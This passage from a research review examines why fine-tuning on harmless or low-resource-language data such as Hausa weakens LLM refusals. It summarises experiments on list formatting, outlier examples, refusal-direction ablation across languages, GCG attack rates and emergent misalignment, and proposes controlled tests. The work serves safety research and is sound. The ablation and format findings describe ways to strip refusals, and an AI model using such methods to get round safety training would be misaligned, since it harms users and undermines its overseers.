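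Rarity does have a place in Betley and colleagues' account, though a limited one. Archaic names push the model toward the 19th century because they are much less probable from a modern assistant than from a Victorian. The modern name of an obscure bird is improbable from either speaker, so it gives the model little reason to prefer one to the other. This difference suggests a direct test with three copies of the same model, all trained to answer the same request for a bird species:

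| Answers in the training data | Improbable for the starting model | Suggest a period |
|---|---|---|
| Modern names of common birds | No | No |
| Modern names of obscure birds | Yes | No |
| Archaic names | Yes | Yes |

The first copy measures the effect of training on bare bird names of any kind. If the obscure names changed the model's answers more than the common names did, rarity would have an effect of its own. If only the archaic names did, the implied author would be the better explanation. The team would need to choose obscure names to which the starting model assigns about the same probability as the archaic ones, and to match the length of the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that an apparently rapid recovery from misalignment largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

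The questions should cover more than dates. Fine-tuning on obscure names might make a model vaguer or less coherent without making it answer as if it were in a particular century, and a test for Victorian answers alone would miss that.

### Values in low-resource languages

*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* is the closest study to a test in a low-resource language. It fine-tuned Tiny Aya models on harmful English text and tested them in eight languages, including Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight and was strongest in languages whose internal representations overlapped most with a direction associated with misalignment. This is a reason to ask the same open-ended questions in every language that users will write in. The study doesn't show the effect of harmless data or of training data in Hausa.

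The effects of political training also seem to carry over between languages. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), training two models toward left- or right-wing positions shifted their opinions in all five languages tested, with few significant differences between languages. The study covered only Western languages, and the training was openly political.

A team working on Hausa could put the open questions to the three models from its refusal tests: the starting model, the Hausa-trained copy and its English twin. When little original text exists in a language, much of it may come from a few sources, such as scripture or one broadcaster's news reports, a problem that translated examples avoid. A model trained on that text could adopt the outlook of those sources, much as GPT-4.1 adopted the outlook of an earlier century after training on bird names. The Bible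 verses that AfriqueQwen inserted into its Twi answers may be a mild case of this. To check whether the sources are responsible, the team could train a third copy on English text from the same kinds of sources. If that copy's values changed in the same way, the sources would be a more likely cause than the language, and a wider mix of Hausa writing might avoid the problem.

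## Finding which property of the data does the damage

A Hausa dataset usually differs from an English one in more than its language. Its answers may be shorter, contain more translation errors or come from fewer sources. If a model refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on the Hausa data than after fine-tuning on the English data, any of these differences could be the cause. Some differences other than language can have large effects even when the data is all in English. In one experiment, rewriting the training answers as lists raised compliance with harmful requests from 13% to 55.5%.

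### Lists and mathematics

That experiment comes from He, Xia and Henderson (2024), *What is in Your Safe Data?* They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on sets of 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, then gave it 520 harmful requests. The table shows the share of answers that received GPT-3.5's top score for harmfulness, averaged over five seeds.

| Training examples | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0% |
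| 100 at random | 13.0% |
| 100 requests for lists | 39.4% |
| 100 mathematics questions | 56.3% |
| The random examples, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |

The last row is the most informative because the questions are the same as in the random set, so their subject matter can't explain the rise. Lists are also common on the web, so rarity can't explain it either. He et al. suggest that training on lists makes a model more likely to open with "1." than with an apology, which would matter because refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer.

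The result for mathematics doesn't seem to hold for every model. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four newer models on 7,473 school mathematics problems and tested the most accurate version of each. The share of answers that a guard model flagged rose by about two percentage points in Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, barely changed in Qwen3-8B and fell from 27.0% to 8.5% in Qwen3-4B. The result also depended on the test, since by the end of training Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the starting model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests.

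To hold format constant, a team can give both datasets the same layout and the same share of answers that begin with a number, a bullet point or a formula. Translating one dataset to create the other usually achieves this, but comparing Hausa recipes with English essays does not.

### Statistical outliers

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) report results that might seem to support the rarity hypothesis. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 100 most unusual examples in a harmless dataset. They then gave the model Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful requests and averaged GPT-4's harmfulness scores on the same five-point scale.

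| Training examples | Average score, Alpaca | Average score, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The starting model scored 1.18, and a copy trained on 100 openly harmful examples scored 3.55. The outliers therefore did about as much damage as the harmful examples.

"Unusual" has a technical meaning here. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's training loss on an example $z$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta)$ describes how that loss responds to small changes in the weights. The example's self-influence is the squared length of the gradient:

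$$\text{self-influence}(z)=\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta)\rVert^2$$

One small training step on $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, lowers the loss on $z$ by about $\eta$ times the self-influence of $z$. Training on an example with high self-influence therefore has an unusually large effect on the model's prediction of that example.

The definition doesn't refer to any topic or language. When Guan and colleagues first ranked examples by self-influence, over 90% of the top 100 had very short answers. They then changed the score to favor longer answers, and the figures in the table use the corrected score.

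*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why short answers rank so high. On Dolly examples, the loss ranged from 2 to 12 for answers of 4 to 9 tokens, but was mostly between 1 and 4 for longer ones. A model predicts the first token badly because an answer can begin in many ways, and it predicts the end of a short answer badly because it gives too much probability to further text. In a long answer, averaging over many easier tokens reduces the effect of these errors. A one-word answer to an ordinary English question can therefore be an outlier even when a paragraph about an obscure mineral is not.

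Self-influence is also a poor guide to the risk of ordinary examples. Wang and colleagues used the corrected score to sort examples from most to least risky and trained separate models on five groups of 1,000. In six tests, damage never fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest. After training on the top-ranked Dolly group, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave harmful answers to only 3.5% of requests. One reason may be that Guan and colleagues used only the 100 most extreme examples in the original experiment, and they found that the damage shrank as they added more. Their result shows that a few extreme examples can do great harm, but it doesn't establish that a whole dataset in an unfamiliar language will.

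### Answer length

Studies disagree about whether training on short answers makes a model less safe. Guan and colleagues found that training on answers of fewer than four tokens made Llama-2 much more harmful on the one category of requests they used for this test. The model also became less useful, often giving a harmful answer in a single word. Wang and colleagues grouped Dolly examples by length and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each group. The shortest answers, averaging three tokens, did the least damage, and the guard flagged only 1.8% of that model's answers to harmful requests.

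Some of the apparent harm may come from the guard mislabeling harmless replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions whose answers were single letters. The share of replies that the guard flagged rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% in Qwen3-8B. But the models had often learned to answer everything with a letter, including harmful requests, and the guard marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. A similar error may have inflated the rise that Paramkusham measured after training Gemma on medical exam questions.

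Long answers may also be risky. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the examples most likely to weaken refusals tended to have longer answers and more open-ended questions. Together, these studies don't support a rule that either short or long answers are safer.

Matching answer length across languages can be difficult because a faithful Hausa translation may contain many more tokens than the English original. One solution is to train an extra copy of the model on English answers to the same questions, expanded to about as many tokens as the Hausa answers. If that copy loses as many refusals as the Hausa one, length is a plausible cause of the loss.

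Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend measuring the perplexity of a fine-tuned model's answers, since high values can reveal gibberish that a guard model misclassifies as harmful. They used GPT-2 to measure it in English. A team working in Hausa would need a model that predicts Hausa well, or a native speaker to read the answers.

### Errors and training loss

None of these studies tested whether errors in the training answers weaken refusals, although errors are an obvious possible cause when the data is in a rare language. A team can test this with data like the faulty Irish examples in the study by Hawkins and colleagues, either by correcting the errors or by adding matching ones to the English version. Random spelling mistakes would be a poor substitute for mistranslations, which are often fluent but wrong.

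Training loss is harder to control for. A model usually starts with a higher loss on a language that was rare in its pretraining data, so after one epoch the Hausa copy may have learned less of its task than the English copy. This can distort the comparison because safety doesn't always decline steadily during training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it generally got worse in the first two epochs and then improved, though Llama-3.2-1B remained less safe on average. A team that stopped both copies after one epoch might therefore be comparing them at different points in this decline and recovery.

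They recommend choosing training settings by how well the model does its new task. As in the proposed Racket experiment, a team should therefore compare its copies twice, once after equal amounts of training and again when they have learned the task equally well.

Translation errors are an avoidable fault in the data, but a high loss is partly what makes data rare for a model. Suppose the model trained on Hausa is less safe than the one trained on English after equal training, but just as safe once both have the same loss. Rarity would still have contributed to the damage, by changing how much the model had learned at a given point. The remedy would be to adjust the amount of training rather than to avoid Hausa.

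### Likeness to safety data

Harmless data may also do more damage when it resembles the examples that taught a model to refuse. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Developers seldom publish their safety data, so the team did its own safety training on the base version of Llama-2-7B. The full safety set paired 7,774 harmful prompts with answers from Meta's chat model.

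The team trained some copies on the safety examples most similar to the planned fine-tuning data, some on the least similar and some on a random selection. It measured similarity by comparing a model's internal representations of the examples. The team then fine-tuned the copies on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table shows the share of unsafe answers after this fine-tuning.

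| Fine-tuning data | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| SAMSum | 5,000 | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| SAMSum | 1,000 | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |

The most similar safety data gave worse results than the least similar in all four comparisons, by 3 to 7 points. The largest difference in the study was 10.3 points. But the random selection did worst in one row, which suggests that chance could account for differences of this size. The amount of safety data had a larger effect. With all 7,774 examples, the rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 32.3%, compared with 55.3% with no safety training.

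If similarity to the safety data does matter, training on a rare language might do less damage than training on English, because most of that data is in English. That would fit the results of Hawkins and colleagues, who found no sign that rarer languages did more harm. However, a model may represent a Hausa sentence and its English translation in much the same way, so a team should measure the similarity instead of assuming it is low. It can do this with an openly documented model such as Olmo 3.

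A dataset's similarity to safety data is a separate property from its similarity to harmful data. When He and colleagues trained Llama-2 on the 100 Alpaca examples whose internal representations were most similar to those of harmful examples, it complied with 71.0% of harmful requests. Those 100 examples were mostly lists, so format may explain part of this result too. A team can measure both kinds of similarity in its rare and common datasets, then remove examples until the two datasets have matching averages on both measures.

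Fine-tuning may also erode safety when the examples in a dataset are too similar to one another. In the Llama-2 study, 100 examples from a single cluster of similar Alpaca questions did more damage than 100 chosen for their likeness to harmful data (56.3% against 40.7%). The cluster consisted of list questions, so either the similarity or the list format could have caused the damage. Still, similarity is a serious alternative to rarity as an explanation when a rare-language dataset comes from only a few sources.

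Another property to check is whether the data includes answers to harmless requests that the model initially refuses. *Safety Offset Learning* found that training a model to answer such requests can also weaken its refusals of harmful ones.

### Scoring the risk of single examples

Instead of testing one property at a time, a team can estimate how much each example is likely to weaken refusals. Wang and colleagues developed a method for this that looks at the direction in which an example would change the model's weights. It has three steps:

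1. Train one copy of the model on 3,000 harmful examples and another on about 10,000 safety comparisons. The resulting weight changes define a danger direction, $V_{\text{danger}}$, and a safety direction, $V_{\text{safety}}$.
2. For each candidate example $z$, calculate the change $\Delta W_m(z)$ that a single training step would make to each weight matrix $m$ that LoRA adjusts.
3. Measure how closely that change follows the danger direction, subtract how closely it follows the safety direction, and add up the results for all the matrices.

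With hats marking directions scaled to length 1, the score is

$$\text{risk}(z)=\sum_m\left[\left\langle\frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert\Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\hat V_{\text{danger},m}\right\rangle-\left\langle\frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert\Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle\right]$$

Dividing by the length of $\Delta W_m(z)$ stops short answers from scoring high just because they produce large gradients. The team also calculates the gradients in versions of the model whose safety is especially sensitive to small changes. It uses a partly fine-tuned model for the danger term and the starting model, moved some way along the safety direction, for the safety term.

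To test the scores, Wang and colleagues again trained separate models on five groups of 1,000 examples. If a ranking is accurate, harm should fall from each group to the next. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that a guard model flagged after Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly.

| Ranking method | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
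| Weight-direction score | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Safety reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Self-influence, corrected for length | 48.4% | 34.7% | 7.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |

The new score put all five groups in the right order in 10 of 12 settings, which covered three models, two datasets and two sources of harmful examples. A random ranking would order the five groups correctly about once in 120 attempts. On each of two other sets of harmful requests, the order was right in 9 of the 12 settings. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also predicted the order for versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

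These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The team normally chose the partly fine-tuned model whose safety was most sensitive, but in three of the 12 settings it used a lower-ranked one because, it explains, the first choice didn't predict the damage consistently. Anyone screening a new dataset wouldn't yet know how much damage each group would do, so they couldn't make that correction.

The simpler reward model, which just rates how safe a text is, did nearly as well, with an average gap of 43.8 points between its riskiest and safest groups, compared with 49.9 for the new score. This suggests that some of the riskiest examples in these supposedly harmless datasets contain questionable material. Running a reward model first would be an easy way to find it.

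The weight-direction method takes a lot of computation by comparison. Wang and colleagues don't report computing time, but their settings imply about 3,750 training steps for the danger direction, 7,000 to 9,000 for the safety direction, and another 6,250 or so for the trial fine-tune that supplies the sensitive model. In total, that is nearly three times as many steps as an ordinary fine-tune on 5,000 examples. The team must also test the safety of many saved versions of the model and calculate gradients for every candidate example. For a single small dataset, fine-tuning the model and testing it would take less computation. Scoring makes more sense for a team that will screen many datasets for the same model, or that needs to know which examples to remove.

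Zhang and colleagues offer a method that needs less computation and no gradients. It uses 100 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, to find a direction in the model's activations associated with compliance. It then measures how far each training answer lies along that direction. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful answers on one test from 11.0% to 61.8%. When the team first removed the 20% of examples the method ranked riskiest, the share was 32.5%. Removing the same number with an older gradient-based method left it at 58.3%, so the improvement didn't come just from using less data. The filtered model was still about three times as likely as the starting model to give a harmful answer.

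Both groups tested their methods on English datasets. Before relying on either method in Hausa, a team should fine-tune one copy of the model on high-scoring Hausa examples and another on low-scoring ones, and check that the first refuses fewer harmful requests.

### A two-by-two test of language and format

Suppose a team finds that its Hausa data weakens refusals more than its Spanish data, but the Hausa answers are mostly lists and the Spanish ones are mostly paragraphs. To test whether language or format explains the difference, the team can train four copies of the same starting model, one for each combination of the two. Spanish is a better comparison than English because training in any language other than English weakens some models' refusals more than training in English does.

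The team would start with 1,000 harmless questions whose answers suit either a paragraph or a list. Native speakers would check every question and answer in both languages. The list version of each answer would contain the same sentences as the paragraph, with only numbers and line breaks added. The team would train all four copies with the same settings, then give them the same harmful requests, first in English and then in Hausa, and analyze the English and Hausa results separately.

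The table gives invented compliance rates for one test language, assuming that the starting model complied with 5% of the requests.

| Spanish, paragraphs | Spanish, lists | Hausa, paragraphs | Hausa, lists | Likely cause of the extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 35% | 15% | 35% | Format |
| 15% | 15% | 35% | 35% | Language |
| 15% | 35% | 25% | 45% | Format and language, separately |
| 15% | 15% | 15% | 35% | Lists in Hausa only |

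The team's original comparison, between Hausa lists and Spanish paragraphs, would show the same 20-point gap whether the cause was format, language or the combination of the two. The team needs the other two copies to tell these cases apart. In every row, the Spanish paragraphs also raise compliance by 10 points, and neither the list format nor Hausa can explain that damage.

Write $C$ for the compliance rate, with H for Hausa, S for Spanish, P for paragraphs and L for lists. The average effect of using Hausa is

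$$\tfrac12\left[(C_{HP}-C_{SP})+(C_{HL}-C_{SL})\right]$$

and the extra effect of lists in Hausa, compared with Spanish, is

$$(C_{HL}-C_{HP})-(C_{SL}-C_{SP})$$

If format were the only cause, both results would be zero. If Hausa were the only cause, the first would be 20 points and the second zero. If lists did damage only in Hausa, the first would be 10 points and the second 20. The 10-point average would then be misleading, because Hausa paragraphs would do no extra harm.

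Real results will be noisier. The models that He and colleagues trained on random examples varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. If all four copies varied that much and the team trained each with five seeds (20 runs), the average effect of Hausa would have to be about 7.5 points to be distinguishable from chance. The extra effect of lists in Hausa would have to be about 15 points, because it is a difference between two differences.

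If the list format explains the extra harm, the team can rewrite the lists as paragraphs and keep the Hausa data. If the language explains it, rarity is still only one possible reason, since Hausa may also produce longer token sequences and a higher training loss. The team would next repeat the paragraph versions with matched token counts and equal task accuracy, and add at least one more rare language and one more common one.

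## Finding what changed inside the model

Suppose a team matches the format, length and accuracy of its Hausa and Spanish data, and training on Hausa still weakens refusals more. The team then needs to know what the Hausa training did to the model. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for how harmless data weakens refusals, and they lead to different predictions about rare data.

| Explanation | What training does | Prediction for rare data |
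|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Overwrites what the model needs to recognize harmful requests and refuse them | Unfamiliar data changes the weights more, so it does more damage in every language |
| Displacement | Leaves the recognition of harm in place but weakens its influence on the answer | Rare data is worse only if it weakens that influence more than ordinary data does |
| Shallow safety training | Changes the first few tokens of answers, where most of the safety training took effect | The damage depends on how the training answers begin, not on how rare they are |
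| Late switch | Teaches the model to turn to a new language in its last layers, which bypasses refusals learned in English | A new language does most damage to answers in that language |

More than one of these could be true of the same model. Most of the evidence comes from common languages, so it shows more about how refusals fail than about whether rare data makes them fail more often.

### The refusal direction

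Much of this research relies on the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Oppong and colleagues used it to study Twi and Hausa. To find it, researchers calculate this difference at every layer for each of the last few tokens before the answer begins. They then test each resulting direction by subtracting the part of the model's activations that lies along it, and keep the direction whose removal reduces refusals most.

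The removal test matters because a difference between averages could reflect any difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their subject matter. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes earlier work on 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, in which removing one direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful prompts and adding it caused refusals. Later studies have found several independent safety directions, or a representation too spread out for a single direction to capture. The refusal direction is therefore a useful approximation, but a change in it may not explain all of fine-tuning's effects on refusals.

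### Languages that share a refusal direction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that languages largely share one refusal mechanism. Training in English could therefore affect refusals in Korean. They translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and calculated refusal directions in several open models. Removing the English direction sharply increased compliance with harmful requests in all the languages. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, bringing compliance close to or above 90% in every language in which the model normally refused.

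The models were still much less safe in some languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages, but that harmful and harmless prompts were often harder to tell apart in the activations outside English. Harmful prompts in those languages may therefore trigger the shared refusal mechanism only weakly.

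Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian (level 3 on the resource scale), Bashkir and Tajik (both level 1). The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with harmful requests in each language after Ivanova removed a direction calculated from one of them.

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
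|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Removing the English or Belarusian direction had large effects on English and Belarusian requests, while removing the Bashkir direction barely affected English. The model already complied with nearly everything in Bashkir and Tajik, so compliance had little room to rise in those languages. Ivanova concludes that directions from the least safe languages do not reliably change refusals in any language. This conclusion is a little too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, nearly two-thirds of the possible increase.

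Bashkir may still share the English refusal mechanism despite the poor transfer. The model complies with 88% of harmful Bashkir requests, which leaves few refusals to measure, so the difference between the averages may mostly reflect the subject of the prompts. The layer also matters, because Ivanova compared the languages at layer 30, where the English direction was most effective, but the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik one at around layers 20 to 25. When Ivanova added the English direction to the activations, compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the English mechanism can produce refusals in both languages. The study covers one model, and the person who checked the machine translations was not a native speaker of any of the three added languages.

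A shared mechanism would explain how training on English alone could make Tiny Aya less safe in Korean, but not why safety fell more in Korean than in English. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved representations of harmful prompts along the starting model's refusal direction. The shift was about 3.5 units in both languages, and the difference of 0.08 units is compatible with zero.

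One possible reason is that more Korean prompts were only just triggering a refusal before fine-tuning, so the same shift pushed more of them below the threshold. Tiny Aya originally refused fewer of the harmful requests in Korean (59.8%) than in English (71.1%), which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it. If it holds for low-resource languages, the loss of refusals would depend more on how rare the user's language is than on how rare the training data is. Refusals in Hausa, for example, could be the first to disappear after any fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on ordinary English, because few Hausa prompts trigger them strongly.

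### Safety-related weights

Poppi and colleagues looked for shared mechanisms in the weights instead of the activations. They examined Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on harmful examples in a single language. For each of several test languages, they estimated which 20% of the weights had contributed most to the change in the model's answers to harmful requests. Two random selections of that size would share 20% of their weights.

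In the Qwen model trained on English, the weights that mattered most for English overlapped with those for Italian by 90.5%, Chinese by 71.4%, Bengali by 67.7% and Arabic by 61.5%. They overlapped with those for harmless instructions by 36.2%. The harmless instructions serve as a control, because weights that changed a lot could rank highly for any kind of text. In the Llama model trained on English, the overlap between English and each of the other four languages was 98.9%, compared with 49.5% for harmless instructions.

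This is good evidence that languages share safety-related weights, at least in these two models. It doesn't show that harmless Hausa data would change those weights, because all the training examples in the main experiments were harmful. When Poppi and colleagues kept the shared weights fixed and repeated the training, the models still became unsafe through changes to other weights.

They also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that a member of the public had fine-tuned on Turkish instructions. It gave unsafe answers to 2.9% of harmful requests in Turkish. In each of five other languages, its rate of unsafe answers was within about two percentage points of the original model's. Adapting a model to another language evidently doesn't have to disrupt the weights its refusals depend on. But Turkish is fairly well-resourced, and they don't report whether the training data included examples of refusals.

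### Forgetting or displacement

If fine-tuning erased what a model had learned about safety, its activations should no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers can check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to sort prompts using only a weighted sum of the model's activations.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports that harmful and harmless requests can still be told apart inside the model after harmless fine-tuning. The paper takes one measurement at the end of the user's request, which mostly tracks what the request is about, and another at the end of the chat template, just before the answer, which more closely tracks whether the model will refuse. Harmless fine-tuning lowered the second measurement and left the first largely intact. That pattern fits displacement, but the question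 isn't settled. The paper also cites a team that found audio models still recognize harm after fine-tuning, but that asserts fine-tuning overwrites both kinds of information in text models.

A probe can show that information about harm is present, but not whether the model still uses it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) goes further by intervening on the model. It first uses a logit lens, which translates the activations at an intermediate layer into the tokens they would predict if the network stopped there. After harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance began growing earlier and ended up stronger.

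That comparison shows only a correlation, so researchers then used activation patching, copying activations from one version of the model into another to see whether the behavior changed too. They found that the state of the final layers controlled whether the model refused or complied. This is the most direct evidence for displacement, because it shows that the model can still switch between the two behaviors late in processing.

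Attempts to restore refusals give weaker support. Chhabra and colleagues took the refusal direction from Llama-2-7b-Chat and built it into the weights of their medical version. The success rate of GCG, the automated attack they had used before, fell from 31% to 4%. The original direction still worked even though fine-tuning can change the layer where researchers find it.

However, adding a refusal direction might cause refusals even in a model that no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. When Nikkumbh and colleagues added the original direction back to their fine-tuned Tiny Aya, flagged answers to 80 harmful Korean requests fell from 21.2% to 1.2%, but the model also refused 25% of harmless requests. A better test of displacement would check whether adding the direction restores refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

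*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares loss landscapes, which show how a model's prediction error changes as its weights move in chosen directions. After fine-tuning Llama-3 8B, the landscape for harmful content differed from the original by 1.46%, while the one for general instructions differed by 20.37%. The paper treats this as direct evidence that fine-tuning preserves safety mechanisms. This evidence is less direct than evidence from patching, because two models could be at different points on similar landscapes and behave differently.

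The refusal direction can also move. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recalculated it during harmless instruction training in three models and measured the angle between the new and original directions. The largest shift came early in training, often within the first epoch, and the direction consistently changed a lot in layers near the output. This shift may contribute to the loss of safety, but that is only the paper's guess.

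A team should therefore measure how strongly harmful prompts still activate the original refusal direction, and also recalculate that direction in the fine-tuned model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) treats these two measurements as signs of different mechanisms. With only the first, the team might conclude that the refusal signal had disappeared when it had actually moved to a new direction.

### The first words of an answer

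Shallow safety training concerns where in the answer refusals fail, whereas displacement concerns where in the network they fail. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes safety training as shallow when it mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of its answer. Safety-trained models differed most at those positions from their versions without safety training. A model without safety training also became about as safe as a safety-trained one when the researchers made its answers start with a simple refusal phrase.

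*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains why training might have this effect. A pretrained model tends to continue a text the way it began, so even a model without safety training will probably refuse once its answer starts with an apology. Suppose such a model gives a probability of 1% to the first token of a refusal and 90% to each later token, given the ones before it. The training loss is $-\ln 0.01\approx 4.6$ for the first token and $-\ln 0.9\approx 0.1$ for each of the others. Training therefore pushes the model much harder to change the opening than to change the rest.

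Refusals that depend on a few tokens would be easy to disrupt, which could explain why training on lists did so much damage in the experiments by He and colleagues. This explanation would apply to common and rare data alike. An English dataset in which every answer starts with the same direct phrase might do much more damage than a Hausa dataset whose answers open in varied ways.

The Korean results complicate this, because training Tiny Aya only on English instructions raised the flagged share of its Korean answers even though the training data contained no Korean openings. The model may have learned a general habit of answering at once that carried over to Korean. A team could test this by comparing the probabilities that the starting and fine-tuned models give to each token in a fixed set of English and Korean refusals. If shallow safety training is the right explanation, the probabilities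 should drop mainly at the start of the refusals in both languages.

Such a result would be compatible with displacement. A model could detect a harmful request without this triggering an apology, and then continue the harmful answer it had started.

### A late switch to the new language

Models trained mostly on English often represent text in terms close to English in their middle layers, even when answering in another language. In an explanation specific to new languages, Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that safety depends on English remaining dominant in the late layers, and that switching to the new language there bypasses refusals.

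They examined four of their Llama models, fine-tuned on Newari or an invented language derived from it. They gave each model 51 harmful questions in its new language. With a logit lens, they measured the probability of English and new-language tokens at each of the 32 layers and averaged it over the first 100 tokens of the answer. The new language began to gain probability only around layer 25. From that layer on, English had a higher average probability in safe answers than in unsafe ones.

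This is a correlation, and the causation could be reversed. The model learned to refuse mostly in English, so when it is already going to refuse, it may give more probability to English words. Any answer in Newari also requires a late switch, whether it is a recipe or instructions for a crime.

Their own comparison of models counts against a simple version of the theory. Two of the four models had also trained on translations between English and the new language. These models gave English a higher probability in the late layers, which should have made them safer under the theory. Instead, the number of unsafe answers rose from 36 to 47 out of 51 in Newari and from 14 to 16 in the invented language. Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that training on translations makes a model prioritize faithful translation over safety. That may be true, but then the probability of English does not determine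 whether the model refuses.

Another of their experiments does suggest that forgetting is not the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to write in an invented language from examples in its prompt and then gave unsafe answers to 57% of harmful requests in that language. Its weights had not changed, so it could not have forgotten its safety training. A late switch could explain this result, but so could the simpler idea that safety training never covered the language.

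To test the theory properly, researchers could use activation patching, recording the late-layer activations from a refusal in Newari and copying them into a run in which the model complies. They would then need to change the language signal without changing the refusal signal. If strengthening the English signal in the late layers restored refusals, even when the answer still came out in Newari, the switch would be a cause. But the switch still couldn't explain the damage to English answers, or to Korean ones after English-only training.

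### How far fine-tuning moves a model

If fine-tuning erodes safety behavior by making a model forget it, larger changes to the model should do more damage. Rare data should then be the most dangerous if it causes the largest changes. Hawkins and colleagues tested something close to this in the six models they fine-tuned on nine languages.

They calculated the difference between the average activations for 44 harmful and 44 harmless English prompts, once in the starting model and once in each fine-tuned model. They did this about 80% of the way through the network, where fine-tuned models consistently diverged. If $v^{\text{base}}$ is the difference in the starting model and $v^{\text{ft}}$ is the difference after fine-tuning, the drift is

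$$\Delta v=v^{\text{ft}}-v^{\text{base}}$$

The team reduced these drifts to two dimensions and measured how far each one was from zero.

Training on English produced the largest drift in five of the six models, but often led to some of the smallest changes in compliance with harmful English requests. The simplest version of forgetting predicts the opposite, that larger drift would lead to larger changes in behavior.

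The relationship between drift and safety also differed between models. In both Llama models, the smallest drifts accompanied the largest increases in compliance. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small drifts accompanied more refusals, while larger drifts accompanied compliance closer to its starting level. Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B showed no consistent pattern. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that small changes leave a model in an uncertain state, in which some models comply and others refuse.

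That interpretation goes well beyond the data. Each model provides only nine points, one per training language, and the reduction to two dimensions discards part of the drift. The prompts were in English, so training on English could naturally have moved their activations most. With Hindi prompts, training on Hindi might have caused more drift. The results do show that a small internal change isn't a sign of safety.

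Nikkumbh and colleagues tested the effect of the change's size more directly, by altering the weights without any new training. They applied only a fraction of the update that fine-tuning had made to Tiny Aya. They also built two random updates that were as large as the real one in every part of the network. The table shows the results for one training seed. A judge model scored task performance from 1 to 7, and the starting model scored 6.32.

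| Change to the weights | Rise in flagged answers, Korean | Rise in flagged answers, English | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the real update | 3.8 points | −1.4 points | −0.08 |
| Half | 5.5 points | −1.4 points | −0.24 |
| Three quarters | 9.3 points | 1.0 points | −0.32 |
| The full update | 14.1 points | 0.0 points | −0.38 |
| First random update | 0.3 points | −0.3 points | +0.02 |
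| Second random update | −0.3 points | −1.4 points | +0.04 |

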